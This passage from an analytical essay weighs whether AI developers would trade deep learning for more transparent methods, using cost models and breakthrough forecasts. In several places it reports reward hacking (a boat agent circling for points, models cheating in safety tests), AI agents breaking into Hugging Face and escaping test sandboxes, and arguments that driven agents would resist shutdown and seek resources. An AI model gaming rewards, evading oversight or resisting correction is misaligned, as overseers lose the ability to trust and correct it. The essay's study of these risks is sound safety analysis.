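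Changes to the encoder might improve both ability and control. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around the objects in a scene, and succeeded in 86.1 percent of robot-arm planning tasks, compared with 35.2 percent for V-JEPA 2.1. A better predictor alone raised the older system's score to 58.3 percent, so the rest of the gain came from the other changes. If each object reliably kept its own place in the representation, a guardrail could track the child through the plan, and engineers could check whether the representation included her at all. Object-based world models are therefore one of the more promising places to look for transparency, though researchers are developing them mainly to improve performance.

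### Learning from experience alone

LeCun advises researchers to use planning instead of reinforcement learning, which he would keep only for correcting the world model or the agent's estimates of cost when a plan goes wrong. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, takes nearly the opposite view. He studied under Rich Sutton and shares his opinion that systems should learn from the results of their own actions instead of from human examples. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) reported that Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence in London.

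Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia, an investor in Ineffable, describe the company's plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Ineffable wants to build a "superlearner" that learns everything from basic movement to scientific discoveries through its own experience in "a world built to teach it", without pre-training or imitation. Silver raised more than $1 billion in April, and Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, has also invested. The company has no product yet, and AlphaZero is still the clearest evidence for its method. AlphaZero played board games, which have exact rules and an obvious winner, so we can infer little from its success about how such a system would learn chemistry or management.

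In one common form of reinforcement learning, the agent keeps an estimate, V(s), of the reward it can expect to collect from situation s onwards. When an action earns a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, training moves V(s) towards

r + γV(s′)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gradually learns to prefer actions that lead to situations with high estimates. Sutton and Andrew Barto described this algorithm in the 1980s, before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system uses it, according to Transformer.

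Nothing in the formula refers to what the designer wanted. In OpenAI's early days, its researchers trained agents to steer boats in a racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agents learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose each circle earns 20 points and γ is 0.9 per circle. Circling forever is then worth 20 + 18 + 16.2 + …, which adds up to 200. If finishing the race takes as long as five circles, and earns 10 points from targets in the time each circle would take plus 100 points at the end, it is worth about 41 + 59, or 100. The agent that circles has solved the problem it was given, and more training would only make it better at circling.

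In this case the designer could watch the boat and raise the prize for finishing to 1,000 points, which would make finishing worth about 631. The same mistake would be harder to see in an agent that runs a hospital. If it earned points for shorter waiting lists, it might learn to discourage difficult patients from joining them, and the figures would still look good. Someone would have to notice the missing patients, work out what the reward had left out, and design a new reward, which might have a gap of its own.

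Language models can exploit a badly designed reward too, but they start with some idea of what people mean by a race or a hospital. An agent trained without human data learns only from its rewards and surroundings, and many different goals can fit the same rewards. One agent might learn to keep patients healthy, and another to keep certain numbers in a database low. The two would behave alike in training as long as the database was accurate.

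Such an agent would probably also be harder to monitor. It would have no reason to think in English. Researchers often identify features in a language model by reading the passages that activate them, but this agent's concepts might not correspond to any human word. On the other hand, it wouldn't start out knowing about safety tests, hacking or how people lie, and its designers could decide what to put in its simulated world. That ignorance would be a safeguard only while it lasted, and the agent would have to learn a lot about people to do a job like running a hospital.

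### Networks that propose and programs that check

Neurosymbolic systems offer a clearer gain in transparency, because they do part of their work in symbols that people can read. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, is now of historical interest, but it shows how symbolic and neural parts can work together. A symbolic program derived facts from the rules of geometry, and a language model suggested new points to add to a diagram.

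For example, suppose the task is to prove that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, the angles at B and C are equal too. The symbolic program derives what it can but doesn't reach the proof. The language model then adds a point D, the midpoint of BC. The program can now derive that BD equals CD and that the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. All three pairs of sides match, so the angles at B and C are equal. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from mathematical olympiads, while its symbolic program solved 14 without the language model.

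Nobody could say exactly why AlphaGeometry's neural network suggested a midpoint, but it didn't matter, because a bad suggestion could waste time but couldn't make a false proof pass. General-purpose language models have since far surpassed AlphaGeometry, but proof checkers such as Lean offer the same protection against the models' mistakes.

Program synthesis uses a similar division of labour to write programs. A user gives examples of inputs and outputs, and the system searches for a program that reproduces them. From 2 → 5, 3 → 7 and 5 → 11, it might find "double the number and add one". If a program has ten steps and each step has 20 possible instructions, there are about 10¹³ programs to search. A network that narrows the choice to three likely instructions per step reduces that to 59,049.

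Once the search is over, the system can discard the network and leave the user with a short program that she can read, test and correct, which is more than any of the other methods offers. She can also see how the program will treat a number that wasn't among the examples. Fitting the examples doesn't guarantee that it will treat other numbers correctly, because a program that doubles and adds one only up to 100 would fit them equally well.

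This works best when a short program is enough. To recognise a cat, a program would need to call a neural network, and that step would remain opaque. A program of several million lines would be opaque in practice even if every instruction were clear.

Ideas in science are also much harder to check than ideas in geometry. Yuan Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with a symbolic procedure for revising a network of concepts, and sells the result as a way to generate scientific hypotheses. It raised $13.5 million in March 2026, less than 2 percent of what AMI Labs raised. The company says that when an engineer asked for a strong, flexible and light sheet, its platform produced a layered design like a butterfly's wing, and that the design worked. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got similar designs, though they admit they aren't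 experts.

That comparison is too informal to show that the symbolic part adds nothing, and the company's example doesn't show that it adds much. For control, the important question is what the symbolic part can check. It may be able to confirm that a design follows from certain assumptions about a material, but engineers still have to make the sheet and bend it to find out whether those assumptions are true.

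### Copying the brain's drives

Some researchers want to copy the brain more closely because people learn from little data and the brain uses little power. LeCun's 2022 proposal for autonomous AI partly takes this approach. Besides a world model, it includes a fixed "intrinsic cost" module that works like innate drives. The module could, for example, assign a high cost to a low battery, much as hunger signals a need for food, or a low cost to new situations so that the agent seeks them out. A learned "critic" would predict future costs, and the agent would choose actions to keep them low.

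Steven Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody knows what to put in that module to make a capable agent safe. An agent driven to avoid running out of power has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it. An agent driven by curiosity has a reason to stop people from limiting what it can explore. Removing those drives wouldn't be enough, Byrnes says, because an agent that badly wants to design a better solar cell also has reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. An agent may also need curiosity to learn at all.

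LeCun rejects predictions that AI will threaten humanity, and did so again in Paris in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). He has argued that intelligence doesn't by itself create a desire to dominate. Byrnes can accept this, because the agent in his examples seeks control only as a means to another goal.

LeCun also mentions social drives, such as finding people's joy pleasant and their pain unpleasant. Byrnes imagines that engineers could build one by paying people to watch video from the robot's cameras and rate whether anyone nearby was happy, in pain or praising the robot. They would then train a network to predict the ratings. But the network might give its highest score to people strapped into beds on a heroin drip, thanking the robot for keeping the drip running.

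The engineers could add that scene to the training data with a low rating, but the agent would still search for high-scoring situations, including ones unlike anything the raters had seen. Byrnes suggests that the agent might find it rewarding to watch films of happy people, then learn to edit them until they produced extremely high scores. The critic could make a similar mistake about plans. If it wrongly predicted a very low cost for some strange plan, the agent would favor that plan.

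The human brain shows that some arrangement of drives can produce kindness, at least in many people. Byrnes agrees, but says scientists don't know how those drives work. He works full-time on the problem, and thinks researchers should solve it before they go any further with brain-like AI. He compares the alternative to engineering a new intelligent species and treating whether it will care about people as a detail to work out later.

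A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to LeCun's design and points out that other practical approaches, including training language models on human feedback, aren't provably safe either. This point doesn't answer Byrnes's main objection that LeCun's proposal gives no good reason to expect even ordinary safety. The objection is strongest against an autonomous agent with lasting drives of its own. A robot arm that moves a cup to match a picture and then stops is far less worrying, and that is roughly what JEPA systems can do today.

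### Are language models the safer path?

Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" when companies commercialised language models before agents that learn only from rewards. A model that predicts human writing has to learn what people generally approve of, and Marblestone thinks developers can adjust the model to make it honest, helpful and harmless. Byrnes's engineers would have to build that knowledge into a drive, while Silver's agent would have to learn it from experience. If Marblestone is right, abandoning language models because they are opaque could make AI harder to control.

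The events of 2026 show that knowing what people value isn't enough. The models that attacked software in simulations, broke into Hugging Face and cheated in the UK AI Security Institute's tests had all been trained on a vast amount of text about honesty and computer crime.

How much this counts against Marblestone depends on which stage of training caused the misbehaviour. Reinforcement learning plausibly caused much of the cheating, because breaking a rule can raise a model's score. If so, the misbehaviour supports his warning, since an agent trained only by reinforcement learning would have the same incentive to cheat and no human values to restrain it. But human writing also includes many people who lie and cling to power, and Yoshua Bengio's group thinks models pick up dangerous goals by imitating them. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing language models with equally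 capable agents that had never learned from human data, though nobody has built such an agent.

Developers have also corrected some faults. Anthropic's newer models, for example, break out of its test sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did. One would expect this if language models were close to acceptable behaviour and needed adjustment, though some of the improvement could come from models recognising the test. Marblestone's argument seems more likely right than wrong about where language models start, but it gives less assurance about where they will end up, because developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did when the approach was new, which may weaken the influence of human writing.

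The argument applies most directly to Ineffable's superlearner, which would use no human data, and to brain-like agents whose designers haven't worked out how to give them social drives. Neurosymbolic systems that use a language model to make suggestions keep whatever the model has learned about people. LeCun's planners are in between. They can take their goals from an operator, so they don't have to acquire any in training, but they lack information about what else the operator cares about. A robot given a picture of a tidy kitchen as its goal might throw away everything that isn't in the picture.

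Assran and colleagues suggest connecting world models to language models so that people can state goals in words. The language model could also supply the information that the owner would want to keep her passport. That might be the most practical way to make such a planner behave sensibly, but the planner's safety would again depend partly on a network that nobody can fully explain.

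## Would developers change method, and how soon?

A method that was easier to control would help little unless the companies building the most capable systems used it. Opacity already burdens those companies with delays, monitoring and lost performance. Whether it could push them to another method depends on how much of the burden falls on them, rather than on others, and how much they would lose by switching.

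### Who pays for opacity?

A developer keeps the revenue from releasing a strong model early, but much of the damage from a badly controlled one falls on other people. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion. A developer that cared only about money would switch to a more transparent method if

sH + A > D

H is the harm the switch would prevent each year, and s is the share of that harm the developer would have had to pay for. A is what the developer would save on monitoring, testing and delays, and D is the profit it would lose by having a weaker or later model.

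Suppose H is $10 billion, s is 10 percent, A is $1 billion and D is $4 billion. The developer would gain $2 billion by switching and lose $4 billion, so it stays with the opaque method, although switching would leave society as a whole $7 billion better off. If courts made the developer pay for 40 percent of the harm, its gain from switching would rise to $5 billion and it would switch. These numbers are invented, but they show why a large total cost may not change what a company does.

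D is probably large for the most readable methods. Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that "effective" computing power grows about tenfold a year. This is the product, rounded down, of yearly gains from better chips (1.5 times), higher spending (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). OpenAI's sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability. A developer that switched to them would therefore fall two to three years behind, even if every improvement in ordinary models carried over to sparse ones.

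Companies have so far accepted much smaller losses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Dario Amodei said Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. A company might lose less than that by adding a concept layer like Steerling's, but such a layer also explains much less of what the model does.

### The hardware lottery

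Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" in 2020 for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is the best idea. For decades the available technology didn't suit neural networks. They succeeded when graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be very good at multiplying matrices. Hooker gives the example of a network that learned to recognise cats, which took 16,000 conventional processor cores in 2012. A year later, another team did the same job with two cores and four graphics chips.

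AI companies have since filled their data centres with chips designed for multiplying large, full grids of numbers. A symbolic program that follows long chains of rules, or jumps around a large database of facts, leaves most of such a chip idle. Sparse networks have a milder form of the same problem. A method that suits these chips poorly has to be much better than deep learning to look equally good in an experiment, so researchers may drop it because of the hardware rather than its merits.

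A company that can raise $81 billion in a share sale can afford to design a new chip. Replacing data centres full of existing chips is harder, and nobody wants to pay for a new design before the method has been shown to work. Software used to be an equally serious obstacle, because engineers had spent years tuning it for neural networks, but AI is making it easier to rewrite. Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that AI helped translate into another programming language in under two weeks.

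The hardware lottery most disadvantages the methods that differ most from neural networks, including the ones that are easiest to read. It doesn't hold back LeCun's world models or Silver's superlearner, which are neural networks and can run on the chips that companies already own.

### What could push developers to switch?

Legal liability would raise s, the share of the harm that a developer pays for. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. He also thinks liability can't ensure safety on its own. Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. One reason liability isn't enough is that a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage it from taking a small risk of an enormous disaster.

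"Reasonable care" also depends on what else the developer could have done. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but radios were cheap and available, and the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court could reason the same way about a hospital that used an opaque model when a points system was just as accurate, but it could hardly blame a company for failing to build a transparent chatbot when nobody knows how to make a good one. Liability based on care might therefore spread a transparent method quickly once it existed, but it gives companies less reason to invent one than strict liability would, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was.

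Regulation could work in a similar way. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that authorities should be able to stop the training or use of a model that lacks the safeguards its abilities call for, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Such a rule wouldn't require a particular method, but a developer whose system was easier to check could pass inspection sooner. Developers would gain this advantage only if inspectors demanded evidence that is hard to produce for opaque systems. If good test scores were enough, the rule would give developers no reason to change method.

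Some buyers already demand such evidence. Under the usual standard for aircraft software, engineers must trace the most critical code back to written requirements and test every condition in it. They can do that with a conventional program, but a requirement doesn't correspond to any particular weights in a neural network. Buyers like these sustain a market for readable software, but they are a small part of the demand for AI. Most customers for a chatbot or a programming assistant have never asked how it works inside.

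Failed safety tests harm developers most directly because they can stop a release, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI responded by continuing to train and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If another round of training is enough to pass, a failed test delays a developer by weeks and gives it little reason to abandon the method.

### The proposal to limit progress by agreement

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say this is necessary to preserve human control, and they acknowledge that OpenAI's pause in September did hurt its competitive position. An agreement could reduce that harm, because a company loses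 less ground by slowing down if its rivals slow down too.

They suggest using perplexity as the measure, as Jakub Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. Developers would commit not to go below a certain perplexity until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki admits that perplexity is flawed as a shared measure, among other reasons because nobody knows how low it can go. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set an initial limit or a date.

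Kaplan welcomed the effort but thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A limit at a loss of 0.89, for example, would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his warning that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pre-training might lead them to more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

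The proposal could affect the choice of method in two opposite ways. If each company could exceed the limit once its own monitoring was good enough, a more readable system would give its developer a commercial advantage, an incentive that has been missing. But perplexity applies only to systems that predict text. A limit based on it alone wouldn't cover an agent that learned everything from rewards, so it could steer investment towards the kind of system that Adam Marblestone considers more dangerous. Any agreement would need a measure of ability that also covered other methods.

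### Has anyone changed method for the sake of control?

Anthropic has made some of the largest changes. Its next pre-training run is delayed until at least January 2027, and the company is using the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pre-training and running models, and is moving more than 100 others. It is also reviewing its reinforcement-learning tasks and pre-training data.

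Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts, and that the company kept releasing products as usual. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic lost so little by announcing this delay that the announcement doesn't show it would accept a delay of years.

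Anthropic is changing the data, the tasks and the schedule, but it is still training large neural networks. No leading developer has announced that it is giving up its main method to get a system it can understand better. The organisations that chose a method for its transparency or safety, such as Guide Labs and LawZero, had that purpose from the start. ARIA gave up its plan for a specialised AI when commercial models improved faster than it expected.

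The nearest thing to an exception is a decision not to train a model's written reasoning too heavily. Penalising what a model writes about its cheating can hide the cheating without stopping it, so Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI recommended in 2025 that developers avoid strong pressure of this kind, even though some pressure could improve a model's behaviour in the short term. A developer that follows this advice gives up a possible improvement to keep its model easier to monitor, which is a small sacrifice compared with changing the model's design.

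Some measurements also give developers a reason to keep their current method. Models with larger pre-training had lower (better) scores on Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour. IT之家 gives the scores as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the larger models are also more aware of being evaluated, which could account for some of the difference. But a company that believes scaling improves behaviour has little safety reason to look for another method.

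Companies do look for other methods to make their systems more capable. *Transformer* reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs, and Google DeepMind announced work on large world models in early 2025. If developers switch methods, then, they are more likely to do so for capability than for transparency. The new method would be more transparent only by luck, unless researchers had already developed one that offered both.

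### How soon could a new method arrive?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander offers a way to estimate how soon developers might change method. He is answering people who conclude that advanced AI must be far away because they think it needs a breakthrough as big as the transformer. He starts from Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

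Let T be the number of years since the last such breakthrough. Suppose the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the interval between that breakthrough and the next, and let f be the fraction of the interval that has passed. The whole interval is then T/f years long. The remaining wait is longer than t years if T/f is greater than T + t, which means that f must be less than T/(T + t). Since f is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,

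P(wait > t) = T/(T + t)

The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so T = 9. The chance of waiting more than nine further years for a new breakthrough is 9/18, or 50 percent. The chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, or 75 percent, so there is a 25 percent chance of one within three years. For a breakthrough as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, and there is a 25 percent chance that it comes within about five.

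The answer depends heavily on which event we count from. The table also applies Alexander's formula to two other landmarks on his list, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024.

| Last comparable advance | T (years) | 25% chance within (years) | Median wait (years) | Chance within 5 years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 71 |
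| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 | 16 | 24 |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 | 59 | 8 |

Better ways to train language models are near the top of the table, and systems without layered neural networks, the kind MIRI hoped for, are at the bottom.

His choice of landmarks also relies on hindsight. The transformer's importance became clear only over the few years after its invention. A paper from 2023 might turn out to be equally important, in which case the next breakthrough has already happened. The list also leaves out backpropagation, the method of calculating how to adjust each weight, which became popular in 1986. Without it, the list has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and the next landmark, in 2010. Someone using the formula in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have expected the next breakthrough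 by about 1985. The formula does give a 21 percent chance of waiting until 2010 or later, so a median of nine years leaves a substantial chance of a much longer wait.

The formula also treats each year as equally likely to produce a breakthrough, although the number of researchers has grown enormously. If research effort doubled every three years and breakthroughs stayed equally hard to find, it would make more sense to count effort than years, and the median wait after the transformer would fall from nine years to 2.7. If breakthroughs get harder to find as fast as the field grows, the estimate returns to nine years.

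Alexander thinks the two effects usually cancel out, and computer chips offer some evidence for this. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that the number of transistors on a chip had kept doubling at a fairly steady rate, but that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But those were steady improvements to a known technology, and breakthroughs may follow a different pattern. Alexander expects AI researchers to shorten the wait and calls his estimate an upper bound. That seems too confident, because a breakthrough could need an idea that extra labour doesn't make more likely.

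The argument from opacity depends on a breakthrough that is also more transparent. If scaling would take five years to reach advanced AI, then with T = 9 there is a 36 percent chance that a new method as important as the transformer appears first. If one such method in five were substantially easier to understand, the chance of getting a transparent one in time would be about 7 percent. The one in five is a guess and may be too high, since most of the money goes to methods built on large neural networks.

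Developers would also need time to scale the method up. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but Alexander says companies spent most of that time building computing power they now have. If scaling up took only two years, researchers would have to find the method within three years, which lowers the figure from 7 percent to 5 percent.

Even two years may be too short for methods that need new kinds of data. According to Transformer, companies building world models pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry, because ordinary first-person video is much scarcer than text. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, which OpenAI released more than three years before ChatGPT.

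Alexander expects the leading companies to avoid the risk of a new method as long as extra computing power keeps improving language models. If the improvement stopped, he thinks they would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had. A transparent method would therefore have its best chance then, but only if someone had already developed it, and nobody can predict when that would be.

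### What do experts expect?

The best-known survey on whether scaling is enough comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). For a report published in March 2025, a panel surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Seventy-six percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

Critics of scaling often cite this result, but the question's wording leaves unclear what counts as a current approach. One respondent may have thought of larger pre-training runs, another of everything companies were doing, including reinforcement learning. People chose whether to answer, and academics may see less of the leading companies' unpublished work. They also answered before most of the advances of 2025 and 2026. The survey is good evidence that scepticism was common among researchers at the time, but it provides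 little evidence of whether they would expect a method outside deep learning to win.

Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current approach won't reach human-level AGI, but they cite no poll. They define that approach narrowly, as pre-training a large transformer on human data, fine-tuning it, and then freezing its weights. They classify most of what they think is missing, such as better memory and learning on the job, as "evolutions" of the same approach, because large teams are already working on these problems with leading models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or training procedure, and consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict. Like Alexander, they expect these shifts to come mainly after the current approach stops improving.

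Demis Hassabis gave even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing for AGI. In the interview that Transformer quotes, he said the other possibility was that existing techniques could scale up to AGI "with some innovation". He therefore expects new ideas either way, but is unsure how big they must be. Neither possibility implies that the resulting system would be easier to understand.

Forecasts of dates are even more sensitive to wording. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median forecast for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median forecast for when they would be able to do every occupation was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the later date requiring economic deployment as well as ability, but the instructions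 for both questions were to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year difference must come from the wording.

These surveys also don't cover which method will get there first or how transparent it will be. They are a reason to avoid planning around a single date, and Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to prepare for a range of futures.

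### What if AI does the research?

AI already does much of the research at Anthropic, according to METR, and it could speed up the search for alternatives as well as the scaling of existing models. The chance that a new method arrives first depends on the relative speed of the two. If scaling needs six more years at the present pace, and Alexander's formula with T = 9 describes the search for a new method, that chance is 40 percent. If AI makes both kinds of research three times as fast, scaling takes two years, but the search gets six years' worth of work done in that time, so the chance is still 40 percent. The chance falls to 18 percent if AI triples the speed of scaling alone, and rises to 67 percent if it triples only the speed of the search.

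AI agents will probably help scaling more than they help other methods at first. Companies want better versions of their current products, and an agent can tell from a short experiment whether a change lowers a model's loss. No equally quick and reliable test shows whether a system has become easier to understand. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki writes that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models, and that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but doubts that progress there will be fast enough for developers to use the full acceleration safely.

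Companies could deliberately favour the slower side. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable, but will allow safety research during that time. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A wait gives people time to examine the new model and lets safety researchers use it first. But the company decides which research counts as safety, and its other researchers can keep using the previous model, so a 14-day wait is unlikely to change the balance much.

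AI might also find the successor to deep learning. Marblestone told Transformer that scaled models could invent a way to learn continually instead of gaining that ability through scaling, though he doesn't expect this soon. If they did, a change of method might take months. People would have to decide whether to trust a design they hadn't invented, possibly relying on the evaluation of an AI system they didn't fully understand. A requirement that the new design be readable would be most useful if developers included it in the AI agents' instructions before the search began.

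### Working on the methods in use

Developers seem unlikely to change method for the sake of control within a few years, so making the present method safer is important. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for such work in 2016, long before ChatGPT. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for advanced AI that people build with methods like the existing ones, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought this was plausible enough to deserve much of the field's attention, though he didn't claim it would happen.

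His reasons still apply. If existing methods are enough, advanced AI could arrive with little warning, which would leave the least time to prepare. Researchers can run experiments on existing systems instead of only speculating about future ones. Much of what they learn should carry over to later methods, most of which will probably also involve training. If they try hard to make existing methods safe and fail, that will be a strong argument for slowing down.

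MIRI's leaders thought such methods were too opaque to align, and they may still be right about systems more capable than today's. But their search for an alternative failed, and the leading systems of 2026 are much closer to what Christiano described than to anything MIRI hoped to build.

Prosaic work makes developers less likely to switch methods, because every improvement in controlling opaque systems lowers A, the saving a developer would make by switching. In 2017, for example, Christiano and colleagues showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used this technique to turn language models into helpful assistants, which made them safer to use and much easier to sell. The effect on switching is a poor reason to leave the systems people already use less safe than they could be, but it means that progress on existing methods won't produce alternatives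 as a side effect.

A simple model suggests how to divide the effort. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that advanced AI first comes from roughly today's methods, and that each doubling of the staff in a line of research is worth the same amount if that line turns out to be the relevant one. If x is the share of researchers who work on today's methods, the best division maximises

0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln(1 − x)

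The maximum is at x = 0.8, so out of 1,000 researchers, 800 should work on existing methods and 200 on alternatives. If a doubling were worth only half as much for the alternatives, because they are harder to make progress on, about 110 should work on them. So even someone who is fairly sure that scaling will win should want a substantial minority of researchers to work on something else.

That minority could do more good by choosing work that is useful whether or not developers switch. A verified barrier or a better concept layer can be added to a scaled network, and a points system can replace an opaque model in a courtroom without any help from the leading AI companies. A new foundation would help only if developers adopted it, so its possible benefit must be larger to justify the same funding. The division should also change with the evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in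 advance on signs that would force a reassessment, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. For work on alternatives, a useful sign would be a readable system that matched a scaled one on some open-ended task at less than ten times the cost. A developer that adopted it would be less than a year behind, based on Genewein and colleagues' estimate of growth.
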